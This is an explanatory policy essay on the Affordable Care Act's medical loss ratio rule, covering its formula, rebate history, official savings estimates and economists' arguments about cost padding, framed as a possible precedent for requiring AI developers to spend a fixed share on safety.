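# The Affordable Care Act's medical loss ratio as a precedent for a mandated AI safety share

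## What does the medical loss ratio rule require, and how is the ratio calculated?

Some researchers want governments to make AI developers spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety. Health insurers in the United States have been under a rule of this kind since 2011, and their financial accounts give some idea of how companies respond to it.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 sets a minimum medical loss ratio (MLR), the share of premium income that a health insurer spends on medical care and on improving the quality of that care. The ratio has this name because insurers record the bills they pay as losses. The minimum is 80 percent for insurers that sell to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for those that sell to large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the shortfall to its customers.

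### Premiums, claims and the three markets

A premium is the price of an insurance policy, and a claim is a medical bill that the insurer pays for a customer. The 2015 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, a briefing for Congress, gives a simple example. An insurer that collects $100,000 in premiums and spends $85,000 on claims has a ratio of 85 percent. The other $15,000 pays for salaries, marketing and sales commissions, and the rest is profit. The ratio covers a whole block of business rather than each customer, so someone who saw no doctor all year gets nothing back if the insurer met the threshold overall.

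American health insurers sell in three markets. The individual market serves people who buy their own coverage, including for their families, through a broker or one of the exchanges the Act set up. The small-group and large-group markets serve employers who buy for their staff. The Act as passed drew the line between small and large groups at 100 workers, though federal regulations let states keep an older line at 50 until 2016. The minimum loss ratio is higher in the large-group market because one sale to a big firm covers many people, so the insurer needs less of each premium for overhead than when it sells individual policies one at a time.

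The rule doesn't cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Large employers often self-fund, meaning they pay workers' medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurance company only to process them. The hired company isn't insuring the workers, so it collects no premiums to which the rule could apply. About two-thirds of people with workplace insurance are in self-funded plans, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, an analysis for the health-policy organisation KFF (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026). If an employer switches from buying insurance to self-funding, the rule no longer covers its workers. The rule also excludes dental, vision and long-term care policies.

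### State rules before 2011

Minimum loss ratios predate the Affordable Care Act. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of the states' chief insurance regulators, wrote guidelines for individual policies in 1980, and by 2010 most states had some form of loss-ratio regulation. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) found 29 such states in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, an economic study of the federal rule. The Congressional Research Service counted 34, but its count includes states that only required insurers to report their ratios and states that capped administrative expenses instead.

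The thresholds were low. Cicala and colleagues put the median at 65 percent, and *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation under the Affordable Care Act* (Harrington 2018, first published in 2013) gives a typical range of 60 to 75 percent.

State regulators also applied their standards earlier, when an insurer asked to raise its prices. The insurer filed a projection of its medical costs, and the regulator checked whether they made up enough of the proposed premium. If the actual costs were lower, the insurer usually kept the difference. Only six states (Maine, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina and South Carolina) required insurers that missed the standard to give customers a refund or credit.

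Insurers can fairly easily fall short of a threshold that regulators check only against forecasts. Cicala and colleagues found that in states with thresholds of 75 percent or more for the individual market, more than 40 percent of that market's coverage in 2010 was in plans that fell short of the state's standard.

### What section 2718 added

The federal rule, section 2718 of the Public Health Service Act, *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage*, imposes two duties on insurers. First, every insurer must report each year what share of its premium income it spent on clinical services, on activities that improve health care quality, and on everything else, and the Department of Health and Human Services must publish the reports. Second, an insurer owes a rebate whenever the share it spends on care and quality together falls below the threshold. The department named two corresponding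 purposes, to make insurers' spending visible and to give customers value for their premiums.

States may set higher thresholds than the national ones, but they may not set lower ones on their own. The department can lower the 80 percent threshold for a state's individual market if applying it in full might destabilise that market. Seventeen states asked for such relief in the early years, and seven got some. In Maine, for instance, individual-market insurers had to reach only 65 percent in 2011 and 2012.

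The 80 and 85 percent minimums were not demanding for the industry as a whole. Harrington estimates that claims averaged 87.7 percent of premiums across all private coverage from 1965 to 2010, counting self-funded plans as if they charged premiums. The rule put pressure on insurers with unusually high overhead or margins, many of them in the individual market. Cicala and colleagues estimate that just over half of the people in that market in 2010 had plans that spent less than 80 percent of premiums on claims.

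Every dollar an insurer classifies as spending on "activities that improve health care quality" helps it meet the required ratio, but the statute does not define those activities. Congress left the definitions to the state commissioners' association, which proposed them in October 2010. The department adopted them in December, about a month before the rule took effect.

### The formula

The detailed rules are in Part 158 of title 45 of the federal regulations. In words, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* comes to this:

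**MLR = (claims + quality improvement expenses) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)**

Insurers round the result to three decimal places, so that 0.7988 becomes 79.9 percent.

Claims means the cost of care that customers received during the period, including care for which no bill has yet arrived. The insurer must set money aside for the unpaid part, so the numerator is partly an estimate. Discounts that drug manufacturers pay back to the insurer are subtracted from the total. Rebates that the insurer paid under the rule do not count as claims, because counting them would let an insurer use last year's rebate to help it pass this year. The exception was a transitional allowance in 2012 and 2013. Quality improvement expenses include the cost of managing chronic illness and preventing repeat hospital stays.

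The denominator is the premiums the insurer earned, minus federal and state taxes and its licensing and regulatory fees. The insurer may not subtract fines or income tax on its investments. It also adjusts for payments under the Act's risk programmes, which move money towards insurers whose customers are sicker than average.

Small changes to these definitions can have a large effect on rebates. Insurance brokers earn a commission on each policy, and their trade association argued that commissions, like taxes, merely pass through the insurer's accounts and should also be subtracted from the denominator. Consumer groups objected, and the department kept commissions in the denominator as an administrative cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later found that rebates for 2011 and 2012 would have been 75 percent lower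 on average under the brokers' proposal.

The federal formula is also more favorable to insurers than the one most states had used, which divided claims by premiums. When the same auditors ran both formulas on 2010 data, the federal version raised the average ratio by 7.5 percentage points in the individual market, 6.5 in the small-group market and 4.8 in the large-group market. An 80 percent federal threshold for individual policies is therefore about as strict as one of 72 or 73 percent under the old method. Some insurers that looked non-compliant in 2010 when judged by the old formula would have passed the federal test.

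### A worked example

A hypothetical insurer sells individual policies in one state. Each year, it collects $100 million in premiums, pays $5 million in taxes and fees, and spends $73 million on claims and $1 million on quality improvement. These figures have been the same for three years, so averaging over several years changes nothing.

The numerator is $74 million and the denominator is $95 million, which gives a ratio of 77.9 percent. To reach 80 percent, the insurer needed a numerator of $76 million, so it fell $2 million short. The rebate it owes is $1.995 million, because the regulation multiplies the rounded gap of 2.1 percentage points by $95 million. Customers share the rebate in proportion to the premiums they paid, so someone who paid $6,000 gets about $120.

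Now suppose the insurer had spent $2 million more on claims or quality improvement.

| | Original accounts | With $2m more in the numerator |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $100m | $100m |
| Taxes and fees | $5m | $5m |
| Denominator | $95m | $95m |
| Claims plus quality improvement | $74m | $76m |
| Ratio | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| Rebate | $2m | none |
| Left for administration and profit | $19m | $19m |

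The rebate disappears, and the insurer has $19 million left for administration and profit either way. Below the threshold, an extra dollar of care costs the insurer nothing, because it would otherwise have refunded that dollar. The insurer could also have met the threshold by charging less. With the same claims and taxes, premiums of $97.5 million would give a ratio of exactly 80 percent but leave only $18.5 million.

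Under the older state method the same company would have reported 73 percent, comfortably above the median state threshold of 65.

### Pooling, averaging and small insurers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum medical loss ratio* and the provisions that follow it require insurers to calculate a separate ratio for each market in each state. Harrington notes that when a parent company owns several licensed insurers in one state, each must calculate its own ratios. A national company can therefore owe rebates to its individual-market customers in one state while its ratio in another is well over 80 percent, because it cannot use the surplus to offset the shortfall.

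Each pool has a single ratio, calculated from all the plans in it. If an insurer's large-group business in a state has a ratio of 82 percent, every employer in the pool is due a rebate of 3 percent of premium, including an employer whose own plan spent far more than the required 85 percent on care.

Since the 2013 reporting year, insurers have also calculated the ratio over three years, dividing the sum of the numerators for the current year and the two before it by the sum of the three denominators. In the worked example, suppose the insurer had spent $78 million on care and quality in each of the two earlier years and $74 million in the latest. Its three-year ratio would be 230/285, or 80.7 percent, and it would owe no rebate for the latest year. Conversely, McGough and colleagues point out that insurers with high ratios in 2025 may still owe rebates in 2026 if 2023 and 2024 were profitable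 enough. Those rebates go to whoever held a policy in 2025, who may not be the people who overpaid. An insurer may cap its rebate at what it still owes for the three years, so that it does not pay repeatedly for the same low-ratio year.

The rule adjusts the ratio for small insurers because their claims vary more from year to year. At an insurer with a few thousand customers, a handful of premature births or cancer cases can shift the ratio by several points. The regulations measure size in life-years (one person covered for twelve months is one life-year), counted over the same three-year window. An insurer with fewer than 1,000 life-years passes automatically, and one with 75,000 or more gets no adjustment. An insurer in between adds 8.3 percentage points to its ratio at 1,000 life-years, 2.6 at 10,000 and 1.2 at 50,000. So a small-group insurer with 50,000 life-years and a raw ratio of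 79 percent reports 80.2 percent and pays no rebate.

Claims are even more erratic for policies with high deductibles, under which customers pay the first few thousand dollars of their own care, so the regulations multiply the allowance for these policies by up to 1.736. At the extreme, an insurer with 1,000 life-years and $10,000 deductibles gets about 14.4 points and can pass with a raw ratio below 66 percent. To guard against abuse, an insurer with at least 1,000 life-years in each of the three years loses the allowance if its ratio was below the threshold every year, since three misses in a row are less likely to be bad luck.

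Harrington doubts that this solves the problem of chance. An insurer that sets its prices to spend exactly 80 percent will sometimes owe a refund because claims were low, but it cannot bill its customers for the shortfall when claims are high. He expects some insurers to respond by charging higher premiums at the outset or leaving certain markets. The three-year window, which was not yet fully in effect when his article appeared, reduces the risk but does not remove it.

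### Reporting and penalties

Insurers file their figures for the previous calendar year by 31 July and must pay rebates by the end of September. They can send a cheque or take the amount off a future premium. For workplace policies, the rebate normally goes to the employer, which shares it with its workers in proportion to what each paid, so an employer that covered 75 percent of the premium keeps 75 percent of the rebate. Insurers need not send out very small rebates (under $5 for an individual policy), but they must distribute that money among other customers who are due a rebate.

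An insurer can fall below the threshold every year without committing an offence, as long as it pays the rebates. The statute leaves fines to regulation, and the regulations allow a penalty of $100 a day for each person affected when an insurer does not comply with the requirements on reporting, audits or rebates.

### Are nonprofit insurers covered?

The U.S. Code applies the rebate requirement to any "health insurance issuer offering group or individual health insurance coverage" and makes no exception for nonprofits. Cicala and colleagues say in a footnote that nonprofit insurers were exempt from the rule, but this appears to be a mistake.

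The confusion probably began with a separate part of the Affordable Care Act. Section 833 of the tax code gives special treatment to certain nonprofit insurers, including some Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies, and the Act tied that treatment to a medical loss ratio as well. The 2012 edition of the same congressional briefing, *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Kirchhoff and Mulvey, 2012), says in its summary that the standards did not yet cover nonprofits and would reach them in 2013. The body of the report, however, attributes the delay to the tax provision, because the Internal Revenue Service was still working out how to calculate its ratio. As drafted, that provision counted only medical claims and not spending on quality improvement, which some lawmakers called a drafting error. Congress corrected it in a spending act for 2015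 and backdated the change to 2010. The 2015 edition of the briefing no longer lists nonprofits among the insurers outside the rebate rule.

Nonprofit insurers owe rebates on the same terms as other insurers. The footnote's effect on the study's estimates depends on whether it changed which companies the economists treated as regulated.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lets its members get their cover from a private insurer that the government pays. These private plans, called Medicare Advantage, have had their own loss-ratio rule since 2014. The formula is similar, with claims plus spending on quality improvement divided by revenue minus taxes and fees, but the consequences of failing are much harsher.

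For Medicare Advantage, the threshold is 85 percent, applied to each contract between an insurer and the government every year, without three-year averaging. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for a Minimum Medical Loss Ratio* requires an insurer that falls short to pay the difference to the government, which supplied most of the money, rather than to the members. The insurer in the worked example would owe about $6.75 million if its accounts were for a Medicare Advantage contract. The list of what counts is also a little more generous, since spending on fraud prevention qualifies as quality improvement. In the commercial markets, an insurer gets credit only for money it recovers from fraud, up to the amount it spent fighting fraud.

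Besides requiring repayment, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, bars a contract from taking new members after three consecutive years below 85 percent and terminates it after five. Both sanctions take effect in the second contract year after the run of failures. A contract that missed the threshold from 2014 to 2016 would have closed to new members in 2018, and one that kept missing it through 2018 would have ended in 2020. CMS's *Medical Loss Ratio* page describes the rule as an incentive for insurers to cut administrative costs.

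Commercial insurers face no such penalty and can stay below the threshold indefinitely as long as they pay rebates. The agency does use its power over Medicare plans. *Medical Loss Ratio Reform Can Help Curb Corporate Power*, a Center for American Progress brief that argues for a stricter rule, counts eight Medicare plans that have lost the right to enrol new members since 2020 after three years below the threshold, including four that belonged to UnitedHealthcare.

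## How much have insurers paid back in rebates, and what do rebates measure?

Insurers paid $14.4 billion in rebates from 2012 to 2025, according to McGough and colleagues, and expected to pay about $759 million more in 2026. Rebate totals are weak evidence that the rule is working, because an insurer that changes its prices or spending enough to comply owes no rebate. The Obama administration nonetheless cited the early totals as evidence that it was.

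### The yearly totals

Insurers pay rebates the year after the coverage. CMS and the data firm Mark Farrah Associates date rebates by the year of coverage, while KFF dates them by the year of payment. "The 2020 rebates" can therefore mean the $2.5 billion that insurers paid in 2020 for 2019 coverage or the $2.1 billion that they paid in 2021 for 2020 coverage.

The earliest figures below come from *Private Health Insurance* (2014), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, and CMS's *Health care law results in $2.4 billion in consumer rebates on premiums* (2015). Most of the later ones come from KFF's *Private Insurers Expect to Pay $1.1 Billion in Rebates This Year* and two Mark Farrah briefs, *The 2019 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio and Rebates Results* (2020) and *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026).

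| Year of coverage | Year of payment | Rebates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2012 | $1.1bn | GAO |
| 2012 | 2013 | $520m | GAO |
| 2013 | 2014 | $332m | Kirchhoff and Mulvey |
| 2014 | 2015 | $470m | CMS |
| 2017 | 2018 | $707m | Mark Farrah Associates |
| 2018 | 2019 | $1.4bn | Mark Farrah Associates |
| 2019 | 2020 | $2.5bn | Mark Farrah Associates |
| 2020 | 2021 | $2.1bn | McGough and colleagues |
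| 2021 | 2022 | $1bn | KFF |
| 2022 | 2023 | $1.1bn (estimate) | KFF |
| 2023 | 2024 | $958m | Mark Farrah Associates |
| 2024 | 2025 | $1.64bn | Mark Farrah Associates |
| 2025 | 2026 | $759m (estimate) | McGough and colleagues |

The 2026 figure is what insurers told state regulators they expected to pay. CMS publishes final totals late in the year, and its *Medical Loss Ratio Data and System Resources* page, last updated in March 2026, only has data for coverage through 2024. The estimates are usually close. Cox, Fehr and Levitt (2019) found in *Individual Insurance Market Performance in 2018* that final totals since 2014 had come within 5 percent of the estimates. The error was somewhat larger in 2020, when KFF (2020) expected $2.7 billion and insurers paid $2.5 billion.

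Rebates are small relative to premiums. *The Federal Medical Loss Ratio Rule* (McCue and Hall, 2015) puts 2011 premiums at about $301 billion, so that year's rebates were less than 0.4 percent of premiums. Rebates for 2024 were about 0.3 percent of $509 billion in premiums. Even the record rebates for 2019 were about 0.6 percent of premiums, although they reached 2 percent in the individual market, according to Mark Farrah Associates.

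### Who gets the money

About 8.6 million people benefited from the rebates for 2024, and CMS puts the average at $192 per person. Most of the money, $1.18 billion, went to 5.1 million people in the individual market, who received an average of $233. The average was $190 in the small-group market and $91 in the large-group market, before employers took their share.

KFF's *2019 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (2019) counted 262,000 small employers due rebates averaging $1,190 and 27,000 large ones due rebates averaging $10,660. Insurers reported that year that $76.9 million of earlier rebates had gone unclaimed.

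A few companies and states account for much of the total. The insurer Centene owed $834 million in the individual market for 2024, about half of all rebates in the country. Insurers owed customers in Alabama $182 million, an average of $610 each. Insurers in nine states, including Minnesota and Oregon, owed nothing.

### Why rebates peaked in 2020

The peak came mainly from pricing errors in the individual market. From 2014 the Affordable Care Act required insurers to accept people with existing illnesses. Insurers had little information about what their new customers would cost, and they charged too little. Claims took 103 percent of individual-market premiums in 2015 and 96 percent in 2016, according to KFF (2018). After large price increases, the figure fell to 82 percent in 2017.

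Insurers then raised premiums more than they turned out to need. The Act requires them to reduce deductibles and other out-of-pocket costs for some poorer customers, and the government had been reimbursing them for it. In October 2017 the Trump administration stopped the reimbursements, but insurers still had to reduce the costs. They also didn't know whether the government would enforce the requirement to have insurance, or whether the Act would survive. Cox and colleagues report that premiums per customer rose 26 percent in 2018, while claims per customer rose only 7 percent. Claims were 70 percent of premiums that year.

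These percentages are simple ratios of claims to premiums. Subtracting taxes and fees from premiums, as the federal formula does, would add about 6 points to the 2018 figure. The average for the whole market would still be below the 80 percent threshold.

The most profitable year was 2018, but the biggest rebates were for 2019 because rebates are based on a three-year average. The table below applies that average to the individual market's simple ratios, weighting each year equally. The rebates are for all three markets.

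| Year of coverage | Claims as a share of premiums that year | Average over three years | Total rebates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 82% | 94% | $0.7bn |
| 2018 | 70% | 83% | $1.4bn |
| 2019 | 79% | 77% | $2.5bn |

Rebates are based on a three-year average, so the calculation for 2018 coverage still included insurers' losses from 2016. Those losses dropped out of the average for 2019 coverage, and rebates rose sharply even though claims were taking a larger share of premiums again.

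Insurers calculated the record $2.5 billion in rebates paid in 2020 from their accounts for 2017, 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic began. The pandemic therefore can't explain the record, though it is often given as the cause. HealthLeaders (2023), for example, attributes the rebates to the pandemic's early stages.

The pandemic did affect later rebates. Insurers had set their 2020 prices before patients began to postpone care, so claims were lower than planned. Results from 2020 counted towards the rebates paid in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Even so, KFF (2021) attributed the individual market's 2021 rebates largely to profits from 2018 and 2019. It also noted that some insurers had reduced the rebates they would owe by giving customers a break from premiums, or by waiving charges for telemedicine and COVID-19 treatment.

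The same delay helps explain why some insurers still expect to owe rebates for 2025, when claims took up 93 percent of individual-market premiums. Premiums on the Act's exchanges then rose by more than 20 percent for 2026. If that increase turns out to be too large, its effect on rebates will be spread over payments in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

### Do large rebates mean the rule is working?

The White House's *The "80/20 Rule" Is Saving Americans a Lot of Money* (2014) listed $1.9 billion in refunds among the rule's benefits. McCue and Hall treated the fall in rebates over the same three years as good news because it meant that more insurers were complying. Both readings are reasonable, which is a reason not to judge the rule by total rebates, since either a high or a low total can be counted as success.

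A rebate measures how far an insurer still falls short of the required share after it has set its prices and paid its claims. Three insurers could all owe nothing even though their customers fared very differently. One raised the share of premiums it spent on care from 75 to 80 percent by cutting its prices. Another made the same increase by paying hospitals more for the same treatment. The third spent 88 percent all along and changed nothing.

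Cicala and colleagues also point out that once an insurer complies, its rebates stop, but the threshold still limits what it can charge for a given amount of claims. The rule's effect can therefore be larger than the rebates.

The early figures show insurers moving towards the threshold without necessarily reaching it. McCue and Hall found that the proportion of small-group insurers owing rebates fell only from 20 to 18 percent between 2011 and 2013, while the median rebate fell from $116 per member to $29. In the individual market, the proportion fell from 38 to 31 percent. The comparison is imperfect because 2013 was the first year of three-year averaging.

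The rebates that followed the 2018 price increases are better evidence of a benefit. Cox and colleagues point out that before the Act, insurers that overcharged would have kept the windfall. The rule made them return part of it. Harrington expected the rule to lead some insurers to charge more in the first place, and if it did, the benefit is smaller.

### The official savings estimate

The government also claimed savings much larger than the rebates. Its report *80/20 Rule Delivers More Value to Consumers in 2012* (2013) put customers' 2012 savings at $3.9 billion, of which $504 million was rebates. The other $3.4 billion was "premium savings", the extra customers would have paid if their insurer's ratio had not improved since 2011. In 2014 the White House put the savings since 2011 at $9 billion.

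Nobody can observe what premiums would have been without the rule, so the government had to estimate them. Cicala and colleagues describe its method as taking current claims and asking what premiums would have gone with them at the old ratio (in their account, the ratio from before 2011). As a formula:

**Estimated savings = (current claims ÷ old ratio) − current premiums**

If an insurer has $80 million in claims and its old ratio was 75 percent, the formula implies that it would have charged $106.7 million without the rule. If it actually charged $100 million, its customers saved $6.7 million.

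The first term is weak because the method assumes that claims would have been the same without the rule. But an insurer can raise its ratio by spending more on claims as well as by charging less, and the formula shows a saving either way. The table shows three ways a hypothetical insurer's ratio could rise from 75 to 80 percent. It ignores taxes and quality improvement, and assumes that the rule caused all of the changes.

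| | Before the rule | It cuts premiums | It spends more on claims | It raises both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | $75m | $75m | $80m | $88m |
| Premiums | $100m | $93.75m | $100m | $110m |
| Ratio | 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Savings by the official method | | $6.25m | $6.7m | $7.3m |
| Actual change in premiums | | −$6.25m | none | +$10m |

The official estimate is right if the insurer cuts its premiums. It is highest in the last column, where customers pay $10 million more than before. They may get more treatment or lower out-of-pocket costs for the money, but they have not saved $7.3 million on premiums. The error matters because Cicala and colleagues conclude that insurers below the threshold complied mostly through higher claims.

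Pricing mistakes also distort the method. In 2015, claims in the individual market were 103 percent of premiums because insurers had misjudged their customers' costs. With an old ratio of 80 percent, the formula would credit the rule with saving almost $29 for every $100 of premium, even though the high ratio came from those mistakes.

Even the official documents did not attribute all the savings to the rule. The 2012 report credited the $3.4 billion to the 80/20 rule "and other Affordable Care Act programs", and CMS (2013) used similar wording in its press release. The White House likewise attributed the $9 billion to the rule and other reforms, but ended by saying that the rule "in particular" was saving Americans money. None of these statements gives a separate figure for the rule. All eight insurers GAO interviewed had raised premiums since 2011, and three named the rule as one of several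 influences on their pricing. Eight insurers are too few to represent the industry, but their answers give little support for crediting the rule with most of the savings.

McCue and Hall's estimate is lower, at a little over $5 billion for 2011 to 2013. It combines almost $2 billion in rebates with more than $3 billion in reduced overhead (administrative costs and profit). Their figures imply that overhead was about $0.4 billion below its 2010 level in 2011, $2.5 billion below it in 2012 and $0.9 billion below it in 2013. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the reduction came from the rule.

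Counting overhead improves on the official method because the estimate does not grow when premiums and claims rise by the same amount. For the hypothetical insurer, it gives savings of $6.25 million if premiums fall, $5 million if only claims rise, and $3 million if both rise. The three cases are now in a sensible order, but the method still counts a $3 million benefit to customers whose premiums rose by $10 million.

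## Why might a minimum spending share raise costs?

An insurer below the threshold can comply by charging less or by paying more in claims, and paying more in claims is often more profitable. Suppose an insurer has $100 million in premiums and $80 million in claims, which puts it exactly at the 80 percent threshold if we ignore taxes and quality improvement. For $1 million, it could hire nurses and auditors who would prevent $3 million of unnecessary treatment. Without the rule, its profit would rise by $2 million. Under the rule, its claims would fall to $77 million, it would owe a $3 million rebate, and it would end up $1 million worse off. Cicala and colleagues make the same point about an insurer with $79 of claims on $100 of premiums, which bears the whole administrative cost of keeping claims below $80 and gains nothing from doing so.

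The nurses' salaries don't help the insurer comply either. According to Harrington, the regulations treat most cost control as administration, including negotiating contracts with hospitals and reviewing treatment during or after a patient's stay. These costs come out of the same 20 percent as advertising and profit. Cutting advertising doesn't change the insurer's ratio unless it also lowers premiums, but cutting the staff who hold down claims raises the ratio because the insurer then pays more in claims.

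A second incentive arises because the rule limits an insurer's margin as a percentage of premiums but not its profit in dollars. If claims must be at least 80 percent of premiums, premiums can be at most claims divided by 0.8. Each extra dollar of claims therefore lets the insurer collect up to $1.25 more in premiums, leaving 25 cents for overhead and profit. An insurer with $80 million in claims can keep up to $20 million for overhead and profit, and one with $88 million can keep up to $22 million.

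The first incentive only removes the reward for saving money. The second can make it profitable to spend more than necessary, which economists call cost padding, but only if customers will pay the higher premium.

### The precedent in utility regulation

Economists studied this problem in electricity and telephone monopolies long before the Affordable Care Act. American regulators often let these companies charge enough to cover their costs and earn a fixed rate of return on their capital. *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed that a monopoly whose return is limited this way does not produce at the lowest cost.

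*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university lecture note, sets out the model. The firm sells q units at price p. It hires labour L at wage w and uses capital K, which costs it r per dollar per year. The regulator requires that

**(pq − wL) ÷ K ≤ s**

where s, the permitted return, is a little higher than r. When the limit binds, the firm's profit is (s − r)K, so it can earn more only by holding more capital. If s is 10 percent and r is 8 percent, every $100 million of capital brings $2 million of profit. The firm ends up with more capital and less labour than the cheapest way of producing the same output. It may even buy equipment that it has no use for, a practice known as gold plating.

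Claims play the same role for insurers under a minimum spending share as capital does for utilities under rate-of-return regulation. Cicala and colleagues show that the simplest version of their insurance model is mathematically the same as the utility's problem with a single input.

A stricter ratio would not necessarily reduce the padding, even though an extra dollar of claims permits 25 cents of overhead and profit at 80 percent and only about 18 cents at 85 percent. According to the lecture note, a utility stops caring what it spends as its permitted return falls towards the cost of capital, because it earns the same whatever it does. Likewise, an insurer that had to spend every dollar of premium on claims would gain nothing by either padding or controlling them.

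Utility regulators could guard against overinvestment by auditing investments and refusing to make customers pay for wasteful ones. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2017) point out in *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care*, a summary of their study, that the regulator of the loss ratio has no such power over claims. Utilities also had to wait for permission to raise their prices, which gave them a reason to stay efficient in the meantime. An insurer well above the 80 percent threshold has a similar reason, because it keeps what it saves until its ratio falls to that level, but an insurer at or below the threshold does not. According to the lecture note, the evidence broadly supports the claim that utilities overinvested, though different types of plant are hard to compare.

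While Averch and Johnson were concerned with what a regulated firm buys, Laffont and Tirole's *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993) studied how hard it tries to keep costs down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), written for Tirole's Nobel prize, explains the basic version. The regulator can see what the firm spent, but not how hard its managers tried to cut costs or how low those costs could have been. If the regulator reimburses every cost, the managers have no reason to economize. If it pays a fixed price, they cut costs as far as is worthwhile, but a firm with naturally low costs makes a very large profit. The best contract usually lies in between, with the firm bearing part of any overrun and keeping part of any saving.

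This is a partial defence of the loss ratio rule. It may be reasonable to accept some avoidable cost in order to limit insurers' profits, so evidence of waste would not by itself show that the rule is bad. But the compromise Laffont and Tirole recommend depends on the firm keeping some of its savings, and an insurer below the threshold has to hand over all of them.

### The model

Cicala and colleagues put the two ideas together in a model of a single insurer with no competitors. The insurer charges a price p per dollar of coverage, and customers buy an amount q(p), which falls as the price rises. If the insurer does nothing to control costs, each dollar of coverage costs it β in claims. Effort e, such as bargaining with hospitals, lowers that cost to β − e. The effort itself costs ψ(e), which rises more and more steeply because each further saving is harder to find. The insurer chooses its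 price and effort to maximise its profit,

**[p − (β − e)] × q(p) − ψ(e)**

subject to the rule,

**(β − e) ≥ kp**

where k is the threshold, for example 0.8. The second line means that claims must be at least 80 percent of the price. The cost of effort, ψ(e), is an administrative expense and doesn't count towards it.

Cicala and colleagues prove that an insurer constrained by the rule makes less effort to control costs, and has higher total claims, than it would without the rule. Total claims depend on how much coverage people buy as well as on what each dollar of coverage costs.

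Effort doesn't fall to zero, because lower costs let the insurer charge less and sell more coverage. Let ε be the percentage by which coverage sold falls when the price rises by 1 percent. The model's condition for the most profitable level of effort is then equivalent to

**ψ′(e) = [(1 − k) ÷ k] × (ε − 1) × q(p)**

Here ψ′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, and q(p) is the claims it saves. Without the rule, the insurer would add effort until the two were equal, so that another dollar of effort saved only a dollar of claims. With a threshold of 80 percent and ε equal to 3, the insurer stops when another dollar of effort saves $2 of claims. With ε equal to 2, it stops when another dollar saves $4. If ε is 5, the rule makes no difference, because even a monopolist would choose a ratio of 80 percent when its customers are that sensitive to price.

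The rule could raise or lower premiums. When it binds, the price equals claims divided by the threshold, (β − e) ÷ k, so a higher threshold lowers the price and weaker effort to control claims raises it. Suppose an insurer charges $100 for coverage that costs it $70 in claims. If its effort stays the same, an 80 percent threshold forces the price down to $87.50. If its effort weakens and claims rise to $76, the price falls only to $95. If claims rise to $84, the price goes up to $105. The outcome depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises and how customers respond to prices. People may also buy more generous coverage when it gets cheaper, so their total spending on premiums can rise even if the price per dollar of coverage falls.

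Zhao (2021), in *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation and Insurer Pricing*, reaches a similar conclusion by modelling the negotiations between insurers and hospitals. An insurer with a lot of bargaining power could get prices so low that its ratio would fall below the threshold. It then has to cut its premiums, let the hospital charge more, or do some of each. An insurer with little bargaining power already pays enough to comply, so the rule doesn't affect it. The rule therefore weakens bargaining by the very insurers that are best at it. (An insurer that owns the clinic it is paying has a further reason to accept a high price.)

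### When would an insurer pad its costs?

The argument depends on market power. In a competitive market, an insurer that let its costs rise would lose customers to one that didn't. American health insurance is often far from competitive. Cicala and colleagues put the usual index of concentration, on which 1 is a monopoly, at an average of 0.59 in the individual market and 0.26 in the group market between 2005 and 2010. When their study appeared in 2018, the Justice Department regarded any market above 0.25 as highly concentrated. *Competition in Health Insurance Markets* (Gaynor and Starc, 2026) finds that insurance markets are becoming more concentrated and that consolidation among insurers raises premiums.

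Harrington is less convinced that insurers were overcharging. He calculates that the profits of publicly traded health insurers averaged only 3.5 percent of revenue from 1991 to 2011. A foundation connected to AHIP, the insurers' trade association, funded his research, but the figure comes from published company accounts. Low profits do not rule out weak competition, however, because a company that faces little competition can have high costs instead of high profits.

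The argument also holds only where the threshold binds. An insurer with a ratio of 88 percent can cut claims spending by several percentage points of premiums before it owes a rebate, so it has the usual reasons to economise. The argument therefore applies to much of the individual market, where low ratios were common before the rule, but to far less of the large-group market.

Finally, an insurer can collect the extra 25 cents only if customers will pay a higher premium. This is a problem for the stronger form of the argument. A monopolist presumably charges the most profitable price already, and customers have no reason to pay more for a policy just because their insurer pays hospitals more for the same treatment. They might pay more if the extra claims come from better coverage.

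In the weaker form of the argument, premiums don't rise, but they don't fall either, and lowering them was a large part of the rule's purpose. An insurer below the threshold can comply by spending more on claims or by cutting premiums. Spending more on claims leaves it more for overhead and profit, as in the first worked example, and also lets it spend less on cost control. This option is therefore better for the insurer unless lower premiums would attract enough new customers.

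State regulators can limit premium increases, and about half the states required prior approval for individual policies in 2009. The Affordable Care Act added a federal review, under which insurers had to publicly justify increases of more than 10 percent from September 2011, although the federal government could not block them. Such reviews are better at catching an excessive margin than excessive claims. Harrington says reviewers compare the proposed premium with projected medical costs, and an insurer that bargains badly does have high medical costs. To object, the reviewer would have to know what a better negotiator would have paid. A state that refuses the increase takes away the extra 25 cents, but the insurer can still let its claims rise to the threshold.

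Higher spending on claims is not always wasteful. Some insurers may have been offering stingy coverage or working hard to avoid sick customers, and the rule gives them less reason to do either. Laffont and Tirole also found that strong incentives to cut costs can lead a firm to skimp on quality when buyers can't judge it in advance. This seems to apply to health insurance, since most people don't find out how their insurer handles an expensive claim until they have one. Cicala and colleagues don't say whether the rule leaves people better or worse off overall, because that depends on what the extra claims paid for.

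### Good years and bad years

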